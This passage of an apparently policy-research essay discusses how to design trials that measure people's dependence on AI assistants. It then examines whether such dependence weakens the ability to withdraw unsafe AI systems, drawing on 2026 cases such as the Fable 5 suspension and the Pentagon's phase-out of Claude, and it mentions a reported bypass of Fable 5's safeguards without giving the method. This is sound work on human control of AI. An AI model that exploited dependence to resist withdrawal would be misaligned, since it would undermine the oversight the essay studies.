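These figures hold only if everyone stays and complies. If a fifth of participants drop out, getting 800 finishers requires 1,000 recruits. If only 80 percent of the finishers abstain, an effect of 0.1 shrinks to 0.08, and the trial needs 1.56 times as many people to detect it. Together, these problems raise the number of recruits to about 1,560 per arm.

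The group arm needs more people because members of a team tend to have similar outcomes. For example, a stressful deadline affects all of them. For groups of m people, researchers multiply the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where ρ measures how alike members of the same group are. With teams of eight and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.35, so the arm needs about 1,080 people in 135 teams instead of 800, which adds about $45,000.

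Randomizing large groups is much less efficient. The Bradford trial will have around 136 pupils in each year group. Even if ρ were only 0.02, its 4,500 pupils would provide about as much information as 1,200 pupils randomized individually.

Paying each of 3,200 people $22.25 for surveys, as Zhao and colleagues did, and $40 for finishing would add about $199,000. A $20 subscription for each person in the substitute arm would add $16,000. With the larger group arm, the total would be about $650,000, excluding staff, software, clinicians and compensation for employers.

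Comparisons between the four-week arms may need even more people. If losing all AI changes loneliness by 0.10 and losing only the usual product changes it by 0.05, the arms differ by 0.05, and detecting that difference would take about 3,200 people per arm, even with good baseline data.

A trial this large would be hard to justify as a first step. Distress among companion users could easily be larger than 0.3, so 90 to 175 people per arm might be enough to measure attachment, and a smaller trial would put fewer people at risk. A work trial of the same size would need about 90 teams for the first three arms and at least 15 for the group arm, preferably more, so that a few teams with an unusually busy month don't distort the result.

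### Higher offers for people who refuse

A trial that pays $40 a week leaves out everyone who wants more. The researchers could return to a random sample of the people who refused and offer some of them $100 a week and others $250. They would then randomly assign those who accept to either four weeks or one day without AI. With 175 people in each arm, the trial could detect an effect of 0.3 among people who refused the first offer. At $250 a week, the four-week arm alone would cost $175,000, compared with $28,000 at $40.

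The researchers should make the higher offers only once, after recruitment for the main trial has closed. If people learn that refusing leads to a better offer, those who would have accepted $40 will also refuse.

*A LATE-Targeting Experimental Design for Multi-Arm RCTs* (2026) cites field experiments that avoid this problem. They first elicit each person's price with the BDM mechanism and then randomize the price that person faces, which shows how effects vary with valuation. But using this design here would mean paying the high amount to many people who would have accepted much less. Suppose 75 percent of users would accept $40 a week and 85 percent would accept $250. For every 10 people who needed the higher offer, the researchers would also pay it to 75 who did not, so including 175 people who needed it would cost about $1.5 million.

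Randomizing the amounts also tests for selection bias. If people who accept $250 react to losing AI very differently from those who accept $100, people who refuse both offers may react differently still. A payment as large as $1,000 could also affect the results by cheering people up, so the control group should receive a similar bonus that does not depend on giving up AI.

Higher pay does not necessarily make a sample more representative. In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) studied a Norwegian survey about work during the pandemic that randomly assigned incentives. Official records covered everyone invited, including those who never replied. Larger incentives raised participation, but the people they added resembled nonparticipants even less than those who responded to smaller incentives did.

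Dutz and colleagues distinguish people who saw the invitation and declined from people who never saw it. More money can persuade only those who saw it, while reminders may reach the others. In the Norwegian data, incentives and reminders changed the mix of participants in opposite directions. An AI trial should randomize both incentives and reminders. If a provider shared anonymous usage records for everyone invited, researchers could also check whether nonparticipants used the assistant more than participants did.

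Some people will refuse every offer. In the Bing experiment, Bing's share of searches during the two weeks was 31 percent when people were offered $1, 64 percent at $10, and only 74 percent at $25. Giving up a companion or a work assistant is a much bigger sacrifice than changing search engines. An ethics committee may also reject very large payments, because they could tempt people to ignore a danger to themselves.

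Even a small group of people who refuse the offer can change the conclusion. Suppose 75 percent of users accept $40 and become 0.10 standard deviations less lonely without AI, while another 10 percent accept a higher offer and become 0.20 standard deviations lonelier. If the remaining 15 percent would become 0.50 standard deviations lonelier, users overall would become 0.02 standard deviations lonelier on average, although the main trial found a decrease. Researchers can't measure the effect on people who refuse every offer, so they should report how many refused the highest one and how large the effect on them would have to be to reverse the result.

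## What the measurements say about the ability to withdraw an AI system

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to take its two most advanced models offline within hours. A few months earlier, the Pentagon had begun removing Anthropic's Claude models from its own systems. It gave itself six months, then extended the deadline. The contrast suggests that an AI system becomes harder to withdraw once people have built their work around it, but neither case shows that dependence can keep an unsafe system running.

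### The argument in four steps

The argument that dependence weakens control over AI runs as follows:

1. Withdrawing an AI system costs its users a lot.
2. Those losses reach the people who could order a withdrawal, through complaints, votes, lost revenue or their own use of the system.
3. These people therefore delay the withdrawal, soften it or reverse it.
4. They do this even when the system is so unsafe that they ought to withdraw it.

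Surveys and deactivation trials can test only the first step. There is some evidence for the third step, since OpenAI gave GPT-4o back to paying users after they protested, but hardly any for the fourth.

Reluctance to withdraw a valuable AI system is often reasonable. Suppose a one-month pause would cost society $14 billion, and a possible disaster would cost $1.4 trillion in money alone. An official should order the pause if it would reduce the chance of the disaster by more than 1 percentage point. If the reduction would be only 0.1 points, she is right to refuse. But if she also refuses when it would be 5 points, because users are angry about losing their assistants and the people a disaster would harm do not know it would harm them, dependence has weakened control over the system.

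Lost skill makes this worse. The programmer described earlier fixes three more bugs a day than he did before he had an assistant, but if he lost it now, he would fix four fewer. A system can therefore become harder to remove without becoming more useful. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues (2025) raise a broader worry that people could gradually lose influence over the economy and the state as AI takes over their work, even without a sudden takeover.

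### Four different decisions

When a user quits, she makes the decision and bears most of the loss herself. Nobody has to persuade her that the loss is real, but habit, weak self-control or attachment may stop her from quitting even if she intends to.

An employer that drops an AI tool loses output but does not feel the workers' frustration. It can usually buy a competing tool. Workers may also keep using the old tool on their own phones after the employer has officially withdrawn it.

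A provider that retires a model may lose very little, because most customers will move to its newer one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that consumers worldwide spent $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. Their survey suggests that US users alone would lose about that much value in one month without it. Providers collect only a small part of the value that users get, so they may retire models too readily, which is the opposite of what the argument predicts. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o. A provider can make retirement easier to undo by preserving a model's weights (the numbers that make it up), as Anthropic promised in November 2025 to do for its publicly released models.

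A government that ordered a general pause would take away the substitutes too. Users, employers and the government's own offices would lose AI in the same week, and many of them would complain to the same officials. The argument is therefore most plausible for a general pause, which is the decision researchers have studied least.

### What a month's pause would cost

The average price for a month without AI was $124.50 in the March 2026 survey. Multiplying that by 115.33 million US users gives $14.4 billion. The table shows how much the total changes under other assumptions.

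| Assumption | Cost of one month without AI |
|---|---|
| Survey average, with no price counted above $500 | $14.4 billion |
| Same, but with no price counted above $1,000 | $23.3 billion |
| A curve that better fits the 12 percent who refused $500 | about $11.5 billion |
| Prices 29 percent lower because everyone stops | $10.2 billion |
| Survey average, plus an hour of lost work a week for each person who uses AI at work | about $26.5 billion |

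The last row is only an illustration. About 49 percent of respondents used AI for work, which would be 56 million people. If each saves an hour a week worth $50 to an employer, firms would lose about $12 billion a month on top of what users lose. Nobody has measured the real figure, and the two losses may overlap for people who work for themselves.

There are other reasons to think $14.4 billion is too low. The user count covers only people aged 18 to 64. The survey asked about giving up all AI tools, which ruled out switching chatbots, but respondents could still expect a colleague to use AI to look something up for them. In a general pause, the colleague would have no AI either. Brynjolfsson and colleagues add that respondents may not have thought of the AI in search engines and customer service, which some kinds of pause would also remove.

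The total could be too high because each respondent imagined giving up AI while everyone else kept it, so the prices may partly reflect a fear of falling behind. The 29 percent in the table is how much less students asked to be paid to leave TikTok when the researchers were also asking their classmates to leave. The discount for chatbots could be much smaller, because they are not social networks, or larger in competitive jobs.

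The cost also seems to be rising. In a smaller survey of 502 people in December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median price of $0.52, compared with $11.48 in March 2026. Better models or deeper dependence could explain the increase. Either way, a general pause would probably have cost much less in 2024.

Users would avoid these losses under a pause that only stopped companies from training or releasing more capable models, since they would keep the assistants they already had. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on June 26, 2026, at the government's request, and had approval for a broad launch by July 8. Most users had to wait for the new model but did not have to rebuild anything. A government worried about dependence therefore has a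 reason to act before a release.

### Who would resist hardest

Half of the users in the survey would accept about $11 or less. They represent 58 million people but account for less than $0.7 billion of the $14.4 billion total. Almost half the total comes from the 12 percent who refused $500, who represent about 14 million people.

Consider two imaginary countries, each with 115 million users who would together lose $14.4 billion in a one-month pause. In the first, everyone loses $125. People would complain, but few would spend a day lobbying over it. In the second, 1 percent of users lose $10,000 each and the rest lose about $25. That 1 percent is more than a million people, including business owners who could go bankrupt and people who would lose a companion they talk to every night. They have strong reasons to hire lawyers, call reporters and organize, so the pause will probably be harder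 to sustain in the second country, even though the total loss is the same.

Unlike the first country, the second can also remove about 80 percent of the cost by exempting or compensating the 1 percent, if officials can identify them. Compensation is safer, because an exemption helps little if the people who lose most are also using the system in the most dangerous way, as might happen with a model that is unusually good at hacking.

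A survey average cannot distinguish the two countries, and the $500 cap hides most of the difference between them. This is a good reason to make higher offers to people who refuse the first one, as the proposed trial would do.

### Two models offline for less than three weeks

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. It offered Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted organizations. Three days later, the government imposed export controls after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes the order as the first use of export controls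 to restrict access to an AI model.

Users still had some access to AI. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised that its other models would stay available. The State of AI's *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (2026) reports that running sessions failed and new requests went to the older Opus 4.8. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to choose their own fallback instead of accepting Anthropic's, and to pause any work that could not tolerate lower quality. None of these accounts measures how much work was lost.

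The case is strong evidence that a government can have a provider switch off a model within hours. But the models had been out for only three days, so few customers could have forgotten how to work without them, and the case is therefore only weak evidence about what would happen with a model that people had used for two years.

The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Rozenshtein reports that both sides wanted a quick settlement, the government because a long ban could shake confidence in the US AI industry. In Axios's *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), an industry source said that foreign customers would find it harder to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Users' distress does not seem to have been the main reason for lifting the controls. Concern about future sales can make officials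 hesitate to withdraw a model even when its current users could manage well without it.

The models also came back with a new filter, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but which also flags more harmless coding requests. Someone who believes the original danger was serious could see this as control working, because the government stopped a product, the company fixed it, and sales resumed. Anthropic maintains that the danger was minor because every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. On that view, the government withdrew a system it should have left alone. In neither reading did officials keep an unsafe model online because people depended on it.

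Some users got access back sooner, on June 26, when the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government had its own reason to care about access. Three days earlier, DiMolfetta (2026) had reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency were without the model, although the headline links this to the Pentagon dispute, not the export controls.

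### The Pentagon's six-month phase-out

Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025, and until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model authorized in classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). The company then refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because Claude was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude for military work.

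Many Pentagon users did not want to switch from Claude. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) describes staff who considered it better than the alternatives. Some were delaying the switch, and others were preparing to go back to Claude once the dispute ended. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reports some users' warnings that replacing it could take that long.

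The deadline moved twice, from August 27 to September 2 and then to September 29. Hegseth originally allowed six months. A March 6 memo allowed 180 days, and an almost identical memo on April 2 restarted the 180 days. Breaking Defense (2026), which obtained the second memo, notes that the memo no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". The delay of about a month could therefore reflect the legal and political dispute as easily as trouble with the software.

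The Pentagon also allowed exemptions beyond the six months. But in the same memo, it told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). It presumably thought an unreliable supplier would be most dangerous there. Starting with these systems suggests that dependence on an AI system does not always protect it from removal.

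The Pentagon looked for substitutes for Claude and signed up seven other AI companies, as *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* reports. New contracts do not replace what people had learned about Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that experienced operators know which of Claude's answers need a second look. After a switch, they may keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model makes different ones. The people who had built the most elaborate workarounds for Claude have the most to relearn.

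On September 25, four days before the latest deadline, a federal appeals court let the Pentagon continue the removal. The majority's reason, quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), was that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform certain national-security functions. This is also a concern about dependence, but the worry was that the supplier could change a system the military needed, rather than the usual one that the Pentagon would be unable to give it up.

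The Pentagon case supports the third step of the argument, since a large organization took months to remove a tool that civilian agencies had to drop at once. But dependence was only part of the reason for the delay. Staff who expect a ban to end have little reason to prepare to work without the tool, even if they could do so easily. The case also doesn't show how the Pentagon would have responded to evidence that Claude was malfunctioning, because the dispute was over who decides how the military uses it.

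### Rules on shutdown and dependence

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, mainly addresses whether someone can switch an AI system off, rather than how much people depend on it. It would cover AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. These companies would have to keep the ability to stop a system and cut off its users. After a serious incident, such as an AI causing ten deaths or $100 million in damage, the government could order a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying.

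The bill would require the regulator to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. This is roughly what happened when requests for Fable 5 went to Opus 4.8. But the bill would not require anyone to measure how long such a move takes or what users would lose.

Chatbot users in the European Union now have a right to know that they are talking to a machine. The European Commission argues that this notice will help people avoid relying too much on chatbots, according to News Decoder's *How hard can it be to break up with a bot?*. The article casts doubt on this, citing a review of 66 studies of warning labels on products such as cigarettes and alcohol. People noticed and understood the labels, but there was less evidence that they quit or cut back. A provider could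 also comply with the disclosure rule without monitoring dependence or checking whether any of its users are able to stop.

China's July 2026 rules address emotional dependence more directly, but after they took effect, some users lost characters they were already attached to. A rule meant to prevent dependence can therefore cause the kind of loss that makes withdrawal painful, unless it gives existing users time and help.

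### Electricity, value and substitutes

Societies depend on electricity far more than on chatbots, and they still regulate it. Inspectors can close an unsafe power station because other stations can supply the power, and hospitals have generators for when the whole grid fails. This is a good objection to the idea that dependence always destroys control. It also shows that control requires spare capacity and a practiced plan for doing without. A company that has deleted its manual procedures and dismissed the people who knew them has no such backup if its AI system is withdrawn.

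The comparison is less reassuring if the danger lies in AI generally. AI models share training methods and often weaknesses, whereas a fault in one power station is not expected in all the others. Anthropic's tests of the Amazon technique are an example. If eight other models can produce the same attack, withdrawing Fable 5 deprives users of little but also removes little danger. Withdrawing all nine would remove more of the danger but leave users with far fewer alternatives. People may therefore be able to control each model, because it is easy to replace, and still be unable to control AI as a whole.

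High value is also a legitimate reason to keep a system. If the assistant helps a nurse catch dangerous drug interactions, her hospital should be slow to remove it, and a large loss measured in a trial partly reflects how much good the assistant does. The parts of dependence therefore need separate measurements. The official should count both the loss of real help and the loss that comes from faded skills, though retraining can reduce the second in advance. The official should not count people's overestimates of how bad life without AI would be, although these may still lead people to vote against withdrawal.

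### Which results would change the picture

The proposed four-arm trial could move these judgments, but each comparison bears on a different decision.

| Decision | Would raise concern | Would lower concern |
|---|---|---|
| A user quits | People want limits on their own use but return to their old level within weeks | People ask for less money after the break and choose freely what to use |
| An employer drops a tool | Teams need weeks to hand over their agents' work, and output stays low | Teams finish the handover in days, and output soon recovers |
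| A provider retires a model | People with a substitute are almost as distressed as people with no AI | People with a substitute do about as well as the control group |
| A government orders a general pause | Whole groups cope worse than people who stop alone, and many refuse even $250 a week | Whole groups cope better than people who stop alone, and few refuse |

The same result can have opposite implications for retiring one model and for pausing AI generally. If people do well with a substitute but badly with no AI, a provider can retire a model safely, but a general pause looks harder. If companion users are miserable with any substitute, a provider should expect fierce resistance to a retirement, even if those users would accept a general pause at least as readily as anyone else.

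The last row is the most uncertain, because a team of eight that gives up AI still has clients, suppliers and banks that use it. Good results from such teams would be encouraging but wouldn't show that a country could do the same, so bad results would be more informative. A team that can't manage while everyone around it still has AI would probably struggle even more in a general pause.

The trial would also provide little evidence about the later steps of the argument unless the researchers studied the people who decide whether to withdraw an AI system. They could show managers descriptions of faults in an AI tool, from occasional wrong answers to leaks of customers' data, and ask how serious a fault would have to be before they suspended it. They could ask the same managers again after their teams had spent four weeks without AI, to see whether the experience had changed their threshold.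 If managers whose teams struggled became willing to tolerate much more serious faults, that would be the first direct evidence that dependence makes people keep systems they would otherwise consider unsafe.
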